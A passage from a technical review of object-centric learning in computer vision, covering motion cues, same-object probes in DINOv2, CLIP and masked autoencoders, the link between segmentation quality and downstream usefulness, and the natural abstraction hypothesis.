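YouTube-VIS is a fairly easy test of persistence, with videos of at most 36 frames. Sabri and colleagues suggest adding motion cues to help their method tell identical objects apart. If two identical cups pass behind a box, their paths might show which is which when they come out, even though their appearance cannot.

### Physical objects and simulated motion

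Motion can identify physical objects in cases where appearance misleads. Grouping by colour separates a red block from a blue one glued to it, and merges two red blocks that merely touch. Grouping by common fate, which joins parts that move together, gets both cases right if the video shows enough movement, in agreement with irreducibility. Success with motion would therefore support the natural-units reading more strongly than success with colour.

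Simulated tests make motion an unusually reliable cue for grouping. Kubric's moving objects start with independent random velocities, have no joints, and usually touch only briefly. In a video of a kitchen, a cup may stay on its saucer throughout, and a drawer moves with its cabinet only when someone moves the whole cabinet.

Success in simulation probably depends more on the objects moving independently than on exact flow, since SAVi did about as well with estimated flow. Recent models also do well on real videos, but this is not direct evidence for common fate, because they group pretrained features that already contain much of the information about objects.

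Motion doesn't determine how finely to divide a scene into objects either. A bicycle moves along the road as one object while its wheels spin separately, so both the bicycle and each wheel are reasonable units. But this ambiguity reflects how the bicycle is built, whereas the stripes on a mug are unrelated to which of its parts can move. A robot could investigate such cases by pushing things, or by lifting a cup to learn that it is separate from its saucer.

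## Object information in networks without slots

Unlike a slot model, which has slots to fill, a network without slots doesn't have to divide an image into pieces. If objects are natural units, such a network should still encode them, because information about which parts belong together would help with many tasks. Networks trained on different tasks should also encode roughly the same objects.

### The same-object probe

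Researchers use probes to look for object information. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a small classifier on frozen patch vectors to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. People made the same kind of judgment in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), where participants pressed a button to indicate whether two dots on a photograph lay on one object or two.

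The photographs for the probe came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators outlined the objects. For two patches with vectors $x$ and $y$, the most accurate version, the quadratic probe, computes

$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Training adjusts the weight matrix $W$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. $W$ is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the probability.

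The formula multiplies the two patch vectors because adding them can't show whether the patches belong to the same object. Suppose one number in each vector is 1 on a cup and −1 on the bowl beside it. The product is 1 for two patches from the same object and −1 for a mixed pair. The sum is 2 for two cup patches, −2 for two bowl patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single cut-off separates mixed pairs from matching ones. A linear probe, which can only add, was much less accurate.

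The table compares four large vision transformers. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and the masked autoencoder is MAE.

| Network | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% | – | – |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 78% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% | 39% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 65% |
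| Masked autoencoder | 76.3% | 14% | 13% |

Even a single threshold on the distance between two patches' vectors reached 77.2%, slightly more than the masked autoencoder's probe.

Many of these questions can be answered from category alone, since a dog patch and a chair patch can't belong to the same object. Li and colleagues therefore trained another probe that assigned each patch a probability for every category, and compared the two patches' probabilities. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the quadratic probe was more accurate, so it must use something besides category. Some of that may be position, because patch vectors also encode each patch's location, and two nearby horse patches usually belong to the same horse.

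Li and colleagues also made a test picture of two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. The probe grouped patches with similar surfaces in the early layers, picked out individual cars in the middle layers, and grouped all the cars together in the late layers. One picture can't establish a general pattern, but the late-layer grouping fits DINOSAUR's tendency to merge objects of the same kind, since DINOSAUR reconstructs a network's final features.

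### How the signal fades with distance

Two random patches from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well even if it rarely links the far ends of a large object. Singal reused the probe on DINOv2 and DINOv3 to measure how the probability of linking two patches of the same object depends on the distance $d$ between them. With object size held roughly constant, the results fit the curve

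$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term decays with distance at a rate set by $\lambda$, and $c$ is a floor that remains at any distance. For DINOv3 on COCO, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ was about 0.43, so the part above the floor shrinks to 37% of its size with every additional 5.5 patches of distance. The probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

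On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of patch pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of 64 patches or more. Accuracy was similar for small and large objects when the patches were the same distance apart, so it was lower for large objects mainly because they contain more distant pairs.

The decay with distance weakens the claim that the network encodes an identity for each object. If every patch of a sofa carried the same label, patches at opposite ends would match as well as neighbouring ones. A program could still recover the whole sofa by linking each patch to the next, but a single false link to a nearby chair would merge the chair with the sofa.

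Singal expected some decay because nearby patches have similar features, and so gives more weight to effects that similarity can't fully explain. The probe correctly rejected pairs of patches from different objects 12 to 13 points less often when the objects were of the same class. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed this gap. A rule that thresholds the similarity of the two vectors had a gap of only 4.8 points for DINOv2 and 6.0 for DINOv3.

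The probe therefore picks up a relation between patches that raw similarity only partly captures. But the effect that remains after this comparison is a tendency to treat two chairs as one object, which is information about categories rather than individuals. Singal also links the floor to categories, because the floor tends to be higher in layers with a larger same-class gap. With four layers per network, this evidence is only suggestive. The floor is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe links equally distant patches of different objects.

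The probe linked a part, such as a mug's handle, to the rest of the object as often as it linked two patches within the whole object, and far more often than it linked unrelated objects. Grouping by common fate, which puts together things that move together, would also group the handle with the mug.

### Telling two zebras apart

A stricter test of identity compares two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras in the same photograph. Both pairs are separated by the same distance in the same direction, so neither category nor closeness can distinguish them. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Objects as Addresses* on eight pretrained networks without training a probe. They measured AUC, the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Before they matched the distances and directions, closeness alone gave an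 AUC of 0.79 on COCO.

Similarity between patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63, but the networks' attention did better. A vision transformer computes a query and a key for every patch, and the match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. Sabri and colleagues used 102 development images to choose the best head and comparison for each network, and these choices scored between 0.62 and 0.81 on other photographs.

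Patches on the same zebra tend to draw information from the same region of the image, a region the paper calls their address. Two pixel-identical zebras pasted into one photograph had separate addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 shifted by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's shifted by 1.0.

They then clustered DINOv2's patches by a five-number summary of where each query directs attention. This gave an FG-ARI of 0.615 on 1,587 COCO photographs with repeated objects, compared with 0.289 for clustering the final patch vectors and 0.356 for the slot model SPOT. The pretrained network contains information about individual objects that its final vectors largely obscure. However, the clusters leave the background fragmented and have inaccurate outlines, so they are not complete object masks.

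Nobody trained these heads to separate zebras, and the same summary from an untrained network scored close to chance, so the heads provide better evidence for natural units than the patch vectors do. The heads seem to separate objects largely by location, which is reasonable for still images, where two identical zebras differ only in location.

### Agreement between training tasks

In one of the first comparisons of training tasks, Li and colleagues found a clear same-object signal in every kind of network they tested except the masked autoencoder. Singal's results on COCO agreed, with an AUC of 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for the masked autoencoder. CLIP also showed the same decay with distance. The lack of a clear signal in masked autoencoders would be a problem for the natural-units reading, because information about where objects begin and end should help a network fill in missing patches.

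Later tests complicate this. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the quadratic probe on images of two identical, plainly coloured blobs placed close together. The masked autoencoder had the highest accuracy of the seven networks. It also did well in the attention tests:

| Test | Guessing | DINOv2 | CLIP | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on photographs, accuracy | 72.6% | 90.2% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
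| Probe on identical blobs, accuracy | 50.1% | 98.7% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| Matched pairs on COCO, attention, AUC | 0.5 | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.765 |
| Clusters of final patch vectors, FG-ARI | – | 0.289 | 0.209 | 0.177 |
| Clusters by direction of attention, FG-ARI | – | 0.615 | 0.511 | 0.617 |

A probe can score well on the blob test without continuous outlines. When Tartaglini and Lepori scrambled the patches within each blob, breaking its outline, the masked autoencoder's probe was still right up to 87.3% of the time. Most of its accuracy therefore came from cues such as closeness, and the continuous outline added about 12 points.

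On photographs, the masked autoencoder evidently encodes individual objects much more clearly in its attention than in its final vectors. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that this type of network groups patches by texture and colour. That may be why its patch vectors don't correspond well to objects, since one object can have several textures and different objects can have the same texture.

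The network trained on ImageNet labels, by contrast, came second to DINOv2 in Li and colleagues' comparison. But its attention scored only 0.625 on the matched pairs from COCO, where the original DINO scored 0.608. Labeling the main object in an image doesn't require telling apart two objects of the same category, so the network's success in that comparison may have depended mostly on recognizing categories.

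DINOv2, CLIP and the masked autoencoder learn from crops, captions and missing patches respectively, so their agreement on individual objects is meaningful evidence that objects are natural units. However, the three models are not fully independent, because they share a patch-based architecture and learn from pictures that people took, and CLIP's captions often name the objects.

### World models with a single vector

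Even without slots, a separate vector for each image patch makes objects easier to keep apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information DINOv2-Large retains about which colours go with which shapes in images of 18 coloured shapes. Probes recovered 92.2% of this information from the full set of patch vectors, but only 48.5% from the single vector that summarises the image. Much of the binding probably comes from the patches themselves, since a patch on a red circle contains both its colour and part of its outline.

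*Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024) studies networks without slots, which compress each video frame into a single vector of 50 numbers, or 500 for the harder MOVi videos. One of them, a world model, learns how a scene changes by predicting the next frame's vector from the current one. A static version learns only to produce similar vectors for an image and an altered copy of it.

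To test for objects, Saanum and colleagues took pairs of frames in which a single object had changed and calculated how much each number in the vector differed:

$$|\Delta| = |e(x_t) - e(x_{t+1})|$$

Here $e$ is the frozen encoder. A linear classifier then had to identify which object had changed. With the most training data, it was right almost 100% of the time on simple videos of cubes and of three interacting bodies, and about 70% of the time on Multi-dSprites and the MOVi videos. With randomly initialised encoders, it did only slightly better than chance, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

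The static version was also close to chance. In autoencoders, too, objects were easier to separate when the network had to predict the next frame. This is probably because objects move partly independently, which is also why common fate works, so representing them separately helps a network predict motion. It would help less in a network that only matches altered copies.

The objects are separable even though none has its own set of numbers in the vector. For example, moving a red cube might change two numbers by 0.9 and 0.1, while moving a blue cube changes them by 0.1 and 0.9. A classifier can easily tell which cube moved, although both numbers depend on both cubes. Saanum and colleagues think this overlap may be useful because the same movement produces similar changes for different objects. The world model matched or outperformed a version with slots at predicting motion.

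In a further test on the cubes, the encoder was frozen and a slot decoder was trained to reconstruct the images from its vectors. The decoder drew the cubes one by one and combined them into the right scene, which shows that the single vector contained enough information to recover each cube. But a slot decoder tends to separate simple objects anyway, so the division into cubes may have come from the decoder rather than the encoder.

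### Limits of probing

A probe can find information that the network never uses. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a vision transformer trained to count black rectangles. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer.

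Something similar happens in V-JEPA 2, a large video model whose predictor fills in the features of hidden regions. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested it on rendered videos in which a box closes over a ball. A probe could still detect the ball in the encoder's features 3.5 seconds after the box closed, but after only about half a second, it found the ball in the predictor's output in just 2% of scenes. After 3,000 further training steps on videos of containers, the predictor retained information about the ball, so that information had been available before but the predictor had not used it.

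Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 uses the same-object signal. At layer 18, they isolated the part of each patch vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. A newly trained output layer then segmented individual objects less accurately, with mIoU falling from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing that part with its average over the true object instead raised mIoU to 37.0. However, shuffling also lowered the score for segmentation by category from 44.1 to 39.2, although that task doesn't require telling individual objects apart. The shuffling may therefore have destroyed information about category or position as well. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

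*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two standard controls that would help. One disrupts an equal number of randomly chosen directions in the vectors, to check that the damage is specific to the signal. The other trains the probe on arbitrary labels, to measure how much the probe can learn by itself. The second matters here because a quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large has over half a million adjustable weights. However, the same kind of probe did badly with the masked autoencoder on photographs, so probe size can't fully explain the results.

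*Objects as Addresses* took a patch on one person and replaced the part of its query that directs attention with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. In DINOv2, this moved the head's attention to the second person, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The head therefore uses this part of the query, but later heads still attended more to the first person, so the edit did not change the patch's identity throughout the network.

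A further problem for the natural-units reading is that a probe learns the division its labels specify. ADE20K's annotators treated a mug as one object, but a probe trained on their labels for parts might have separated the handle from the body just as well. The vectors probably also contain enough information to judge whether two patches have the same colour or lie in the same half of the image, although half an image is not a natural unit.

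If a network without slots represents objects as units, they should be easier to decode than other regions of similar size and shape. Researchers could test this by training the same probe on false objects, such as the left half of one chair joined to the right half of the next. If the probe did almost as well on these, its accuracy on real chairs would be weak evidence that the network represents a chair as a unit.

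## Does better segmentation give more useful representations?

A description with one slot per object should make several later tasks easier. Because all slots share a format, one small network could read the colour of any object from its slot. A system trained only on red cubes and blue spheres should be able to handle a blue cube, and a robot planning a push should need to predict changes in only one or two slots. If these advantages come from separating objects, models that segment better should also give more useful representations.

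### Predicting the properties of rendered objects

In the main test on simple rendered scenes, *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues trained 250 models. These included MONet, GENESIS, SPACE and Slot Attention, each trained ten times on each of five datasets (Multi-dSprites, ObjectsRoom, Tetrominoes, CLEVR and ShapeStacks). For comparison, they also trained ordinary variational autoencoders, which describe the whole image with one vector. They then froze each model and trained a small network on 10,000 images to predict an object's properties from its slot, matching slots to objects to minimize the total error.

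Predictions from slots were usually accurate. Predictions from single vectors were usually worse, though sometimes only slightly, and a larger prediction network often didn't help. The comparison isn't quite even, because a network that takes a single vector must output every object at once.

On every dataset and for every property, models with a higher adjusted Rand index (ARI) allowed better predictions. Reconstruction error was also a useful guide, but generally a weaker one. Two scores based on the overlap between whole segments gave inconsistent results, and ranked models as the ARI did on only two or three of the five datasets. So even on rendered scenes, the apparent benefit of better segmentation depends on which segmentation score is used.

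Dittadi and colleagues also changed one object per image in ways that did not appear in the training data. They gave it a new colour, repainted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to Multi-dSprites. The models still separated the objects fairly well, and predictions for the unchanged objects were almost as accurate as before, as one would expect if each slot describes its own object. Predictions for the altered object were often much worse, and retraining the prediction network on altered images hardly helped, so the slot must have lost information.

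Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square, or adding more objects to CLEVR scenes, lowered the ARI only a little. Cropping the image and enlarging the centre often lowered it a lot. All these changes made property prediction worse. The study also doesn't test the harder case in which object properties depend on each other, since they are independent in all five datasets.

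### Answering questions about a scene

Questions about an image can involve several objects, such as whether it contains more green things than rubber cubes. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 transformers to answer such questions from 15 kinds of image representation. They used Multi-dSprites, CLEVR6, ClevrTex and two collections of photographs. Each transformer had 2, 5 or 15 layers and received the question and the vectors from an image model.

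On the rendered scenes, with a 15-layer transformer, large pretrained networks without slots did about as well as the best slot models or slightly better, but they needed much more computation. The most direct comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR that groups DINOv2's features into slots. With a two-layer transformer, DINOSAURv2 was more accurate on ClevrTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA, one of the photographic collections. With five layers, DINOv2 was almost as accurate. Its patch vectors evidently contain the information needed to answer the questions, but a small network can extract it more easily from slots.

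A larger transformer, more images and longer training did not make up for using a single vector. On Multi-dSprites, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained a 20-layer transformer on a variational autoencoder's single-vector representations, using 320,000 images and 3 million steps. It was still less accurate than a two-layer transformer trained on Slot Attention's slots with 40,000 images and 600,000 steps.

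Models whose slots allowed accurate property prediction also tended to answer questions well, but models with a high ARI did not always do so. On ClevrTex, Slot Attention with a ResNet-34 encoder had the second-highest ARI among the slot models but did not answer questions well. STEVE, the video model with a transformer decoder, segmented poorly and had the highest reconstruction error, but its answers were the second most accurate.

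### Unseen combinations of properties

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) used the same method to test representations on objects with new combinations of familiar properties. In their version of ClevrTex, shape, size and material make 192 possible objects. They reserved a fifth of these for testing and trained on scenes built from 80%, 40% or 20% of the 192. A test image might contain a small brick sphere when the training images had included brick cubes and small spheres of other materials, but no small brick spheres.

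The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these test scenes. To compare representations of the same size, Kapl and colleagues also reduced DINOv2's 256 patch vectors to seven, using either k-means or a learned attention layer.

| Transformer | Representation | Vectors | Trained on 80% | Trained on 40% | Trained on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | DINOv2 | 256 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
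| 2 layers | DINOv2, attention layer | 7 | 68.3 | 54.0 | 47.7 |
| 2 layers | DINOv2, k-means | 7 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 46.9 |
| 2 layers | DINOSAURv2 | 7 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | DINOv2 | 256 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | DINOv2, attention layer | 7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| 5 layers | DINOv2, k-means | 7 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| 5 layers | DINOSAURv2 | 7 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better when generalisation is hard. With the two-layer transformer, this held on all three of their datasets, though the gains on MOVi-C and Super-CLEVR were under 2 points. With five layers and the least varied training set, the result was effectively a tie, with slots having an advantage of at most 0.4 points on any dataset.

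Slots saved computation and data. On the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation as DINOSAURv2 to match it, and with three times as much, it scored 3.5 points higher. On the easiest version of MOVi-C, DINOv2 overtook DINOSAURv2 only with the larger transformer and all 40,000 training images.

Having fewer vectors can't explain the advantage, since the other seven-vector versions did worse than DINOSAURv2. But DINOSAURv2 had learned to reconstruct the features of each training set's images before it was tested on questions. The k-means version had no such training, and the attention layer learned only from the questions. Some of DINOSAURv2's advantage may therefore come from that training.

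In a further test, a transformer received the true properties of every visible object. It answered almost all the questions about new ClevrTex combinations correctly after training on 80% of the possible objects, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. Perfect object separation is therefore not enough, because the network that reads the object descriptions can still fail on combinations it wasn't trained on.

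### Slots inside a vision-language model

In their 2026 evaluation, Singh and colleagues used slots as the visual input to a language model. They first trained a small network to convert slots into a form the language model could use, then trained both networks to follow instructions about images. The resulting model can be tested on many question sets without further training. The slot models supplied seven vectors per image, compared with 196 from DINOv2.

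With Phi-2, the smaller of two language models, DINOv2 scored 71.2% on the photographic questions of VQAv2 and DINOSAURv2 scored 63.8%. Random noise in place of the image scored 44.7%, which means many of the questions can be answered from their wording alone. On questions about whether an object is present, DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2 differed by only 0.3 points.

Slots did worse on SugarCrepe, which requires choosing between a correct caption and one with an altered object or attribute. DINOv2 scored 82.1% and DINOSAURv2 scored 76.0%. This seems to conflict with the advantage Kapl and colleagues found for slots on new combinations. But a language model is much larger than a two-layer transformer and can probably use 196 vectors, while seven slots may leave out details that distinguish two captions of a photograph.

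Better segmentation didn't reliably lead to better answers either. All four models in this table use DINOv2. The last, mFRESA, is Singh and colleagues' own model. It reconstructs the image, DINOv2's features and a summary of edge directions.

| Model | mIoU on COCO | VQAv2 | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 27.3 | 63.8 | 76.0 |
| Stable-LSD | 24.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |
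| mFRESA | 30.6 | 65.8 | 77.2 |

The rank correlation between mIoU and VQAv2 accuracy is −0.2, but with only four models this is weak evidence, and it is negative only because of FT-DINOSAUR. The other three models rank in the same order on both measures, which gives a correlation of 1. FT-DINOSAUR is the only one of the four with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset made its features less general. If so, its low accuracy may have little to do with its masks.

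A larger comparison of eight models on GQA also shows no positive relation. The rank correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.26 with Phi-2 and −0.29 with the larger language model, but eight models are too few to distinguish these values from zero. The paper reports correlations of 0.35 and 0.50, which don't match the scores in its table.

Accuracy has a weakness of its own, because a model can answer a question about a dog by using a slot that mostly covers the sofa. Singh and colleagues therefore propose attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA), which scores the answer and the location together:

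$$\text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]\;\text{mIoU}(A_i, G_i)$$

For question $i$, the first factor is 1 if the answer $\hat y_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. $G_i$ is the region covered by the objects that the question concerns, and $A_i$ is the region covered by the slots that most influenced the answer. For a question about a dog and a frisbee, $A_i$ is the region covered by the two most influential slots. If the answer is correct and the overlap between $G_i$ and $A_i$ is 0.4, the question contributes 0.4.

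With Phi-2, mFRESA answered 67.6% of the GQA questions correctly, but its AwGA was only 13.9%. Calculating the overlap without regard to which slots influenced the answer gave a score of 39.2%. The language model therefore often seems to rely on slots that don't cover the relevant objects. But influence is hard to measure, and a different way of estimating it lowered mFRESA's AwGA to 9.5%. FT-DINOSAUR ranked seventh of the eight models in accuracy but second in AwGA, partly because AwGA includes segmentation quality.

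### Using a segmentation network instead

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that separating objects is largely a solved problem. Their evidence comes from networks that outline objects without naming their classes. On MOVi-E, one such network, HQES, scored an FG-ARI of 87.2 and an mBO of 63.8, although it had never trained on MOVi images. FT-DINOSAUR scored 71.1 and 29.9, and Segment Anything scored 84.7 and 69.7.

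They then tested whether such masks help to classify images with misleading backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each segment, places it on a grey background, enlarges it and passes it to a frozen CLIP network. OCCAM then selects a segment to represent the main object. One version chooses the segment with the highest average confidence across five CLIP networks. The other uses the image's correct label and chooses the segment for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For Waterbirds, this is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

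| Masks | Choice of segment | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole image | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | By certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES | By certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Using the correct label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | Using the correct label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The highest scores all use the correct label to choose the segment, so an image that CLIP would otherwise get wrong can be counted as correct if one cut-out happens to work. Rubinstein and colleagues present this version as a way to diagnose where the method fails, not as a usable classifier. Without the label, the gains were smaller, and on ImageNet-9 both sets of masks did worse than the whole image, but the large gain on ImageNet-D remained.

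HQES masks beat FT-DINOSAUR masks in every column, with the same classifier and the same way of choosing a segment. So better outlines were useful here, although HQES learned them from about 151,000 annotated images, and Segment Anything trained on 11 million. Rubinstein and colleagues defend such supervision by arguing that object-centric learning should use all available data, and that infants don't learn from still images alone either. But human outlines, unlike the motion and depth cues available to infants, specify which things people count as objects.

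### Planning with slots

A world model for planning predicts how an action will change the scene. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, built one on the slots of SlotContrast, the video model that keeps each object in the same slot. In PushT, their main task, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 best and samples again around them, for 30 rounds. It judges each sequence by how close the $K$ predicted slots $\hat z_k$ are to the slots of an image of the goal:

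$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat z_k - z_{k,\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

This comparison works only if each slot describes the same object in both images. If slot 2 held the block in the prediction and the disc in the goal image, the planner would penalise a perfect plan.

Nazirjonov and colleagues varied segmentation quality by saving SlotContrast at different points in its training, then trained the same kind of world model on each version. Planning success on PushT correlated strongly with both FG-ARI (0.96) and mBO (0.94). The gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. Later versions had also trained for longer, so their slots may have improved in ways other than segmentation.

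Changes to the model's input and training could also make up for poor slots. With VideoSAUR, whose slots split the objects and mixed them with the background, planning succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. Success with VideoSAUR rose to 85.3% when the model also received the disc's position and, during training, had to predict a hidden slot from the others. With SlotContrast, adding the position made almost no difference.

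On the second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, better segmentation soon stopped helping. The arm covers far more pixels than the cube and dominates the segmentation scores, but success depends on where the cube ends up. Random actions already succeed 48% of the time on this task, which leaves less room for improvement.

Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the appearance of the scenes. On PushT, the slot model performed best with new object colours, but a world model that used DINOv2's patch vectors without slots was only moderately affected. A single-vector world model trained from scratch failed badly. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from the pretrained features. All the models failed when an object's shape changed, since shape also affects how the object moves when the disc pushes it.

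Other planners use tree search, which explores branching sequences of possible actions. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested ObjectZero, a slot-based planner of this kind, on reaching for an object and lifting a block. It outperformed other slot-based agents but did only about as well as EfficientZeroV2, the system without slots that it builds on.

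COMET, a later model from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), learns to give more weight to the slots that matter for a decision. Across eight tasks, its average score early in training was higher than those of the slot-based and slot-free agents it was compared with. It did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube, probably because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot. Another slot-based agent did better on these two tasks with the same encoders, so the effect of a segmentation error depends on the agent using the slots.

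Slots can be useful for planning even if they don't correspond to whole objects. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contents of the slots fixed and predicts only how their masks move. It reports better planning on six flat tasks and four robot-arm tasks, although a slot may cover several objects, part of one, or the background.

Part of Slot-JEPA's improvement may come from how it compares masks. If a predicted mask covers one patch and the goal mask covers another, the squared error is 2 whether the patches are 1 or 10 steps apart. Slot-JEPA instead measures how far the mask would have to move, so the planner can detect when an action brings the mask closer to the goal.

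### Why the studies disagree

Segmentation and usefulness are strongly correlated in Dittadi and colleagues' study but not in Singh and colleagues' study. The difference between rendered scenes and photographs doesn't fully explain this, since Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that the ARI predicted usefulness poorly on ClevrTex, which is rendered. The correlation also depends on the task. A property predictor takes one slot at a time as input, so it fails if a sphere's colour is in one slot and its shape is in another. A transformer that processes all the slots together can combine them, so it depends less on clean separation.

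The models in Dittadi and colleagues' study also learned everything from the same simple images. An object in CLEVR has only a few properties, and a slot that covers the right pixels usually encodes them. Papa and colleagues' correlation on repainted objects comes from a similar setting. Questions about photographs can require knowledge of thousands of kinds of things, and models get most of that knowledge from pretraining. FT-DINOSAUR's results suggest that two slots can then have the same mask but encode very different information about the object.

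The choice of score also explains some of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues used overlap scores, which were also unreliable in Dittadi and colleagues' study. A slot that includes some of the floor gets a lower overlap score but may still describe the object well.

The benefits of better segmentation are clearest when little else changes, as in the comparisons between two sets of masks in OCCAM and between successive versions of SlotContrast. These results support the idea that separating objects is useful in itself. In comparisons between whole models, differences in features, training and the network that reads the slots can easily outweigh the effect of better segmentation.

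## Arguments that physical objects are natural abstractions

Separating objects can help a network plan or answer questions, but a division that helps with one task isn't necessarily natural. Wentworth's argument that physical objects are natural units doesn't depend on a particular task. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth starts from the observation that most details of a physical system have no predictable effect on anything far away. For example, a resistor contains a vast number of moving molecules, but the rest of the circuit depends only on the current through the resistor and the voltage across it.

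The details get lost because influence spreads step by step, and each step adds noise. If elastic balls bounce around in a box, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where they started. Eventually an observer can predict only what follows from the quantities that stay constant, which are the balls' total energy, their number and the volume of the box. "Far away" can therefore mean later in time as well as more distant in space.

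In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain why this should lead different learners to similar concepts. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction of movement, but the motion of each hair has no effect that the mouse could predict. Many other creatures near the cat would need the same summary, even if they had different goals.

### A rigid body in twelve numbers

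A 100-gram block of wood contains about 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. With three numbers for each atom's position and three for its velocity, a full description needs almost 5 × 10²⁵ numbers. But the atoms keep nearly the same places relative to each other, so the position of atom $i$ at time $t$ is approximately

$$r_i(t) = c(t) + R(t)\,b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the atom's fixed place in the block's own coordinates, $c$ is the position of the block's centre, and $R$ is the block's orientation. Position and orientation take three numbers each. Their rates of change, the velocity $v$ and the angular velocity $\omega$, take another six and give the velocity of every atom:

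$$\dot r_i = v + \omega \times (r_i - c)$$

For example, suppose the block moves right at 1 metre per second while turning anticlockwise at 5 radians per second. An atom 2 centimetres above the centre moves left relative to the centre at 0.1 metres per second, so overall it moves right at 0.9 metres per second.

A learner also needs the block's mass and shape, but these stay constant, so it can store them once. The twelve numbers are then enough for most distant predictions, such as whether the block will hit a cup, but not for predicting the sound of a knock on the wood or how heat spreads through it.

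An object's colour isn't one of the twelve numbers, but light carries information about it to any camera in the room. Colour is therefore also a short summary that is relevant far from the object, and encoding it should help a learner that receives only images.

### The two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state exactly when one learner's summary must also be available to another. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. For two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, *mediation*, is that once a learner knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives any more information about the other:

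$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second, *redundancy*, is that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

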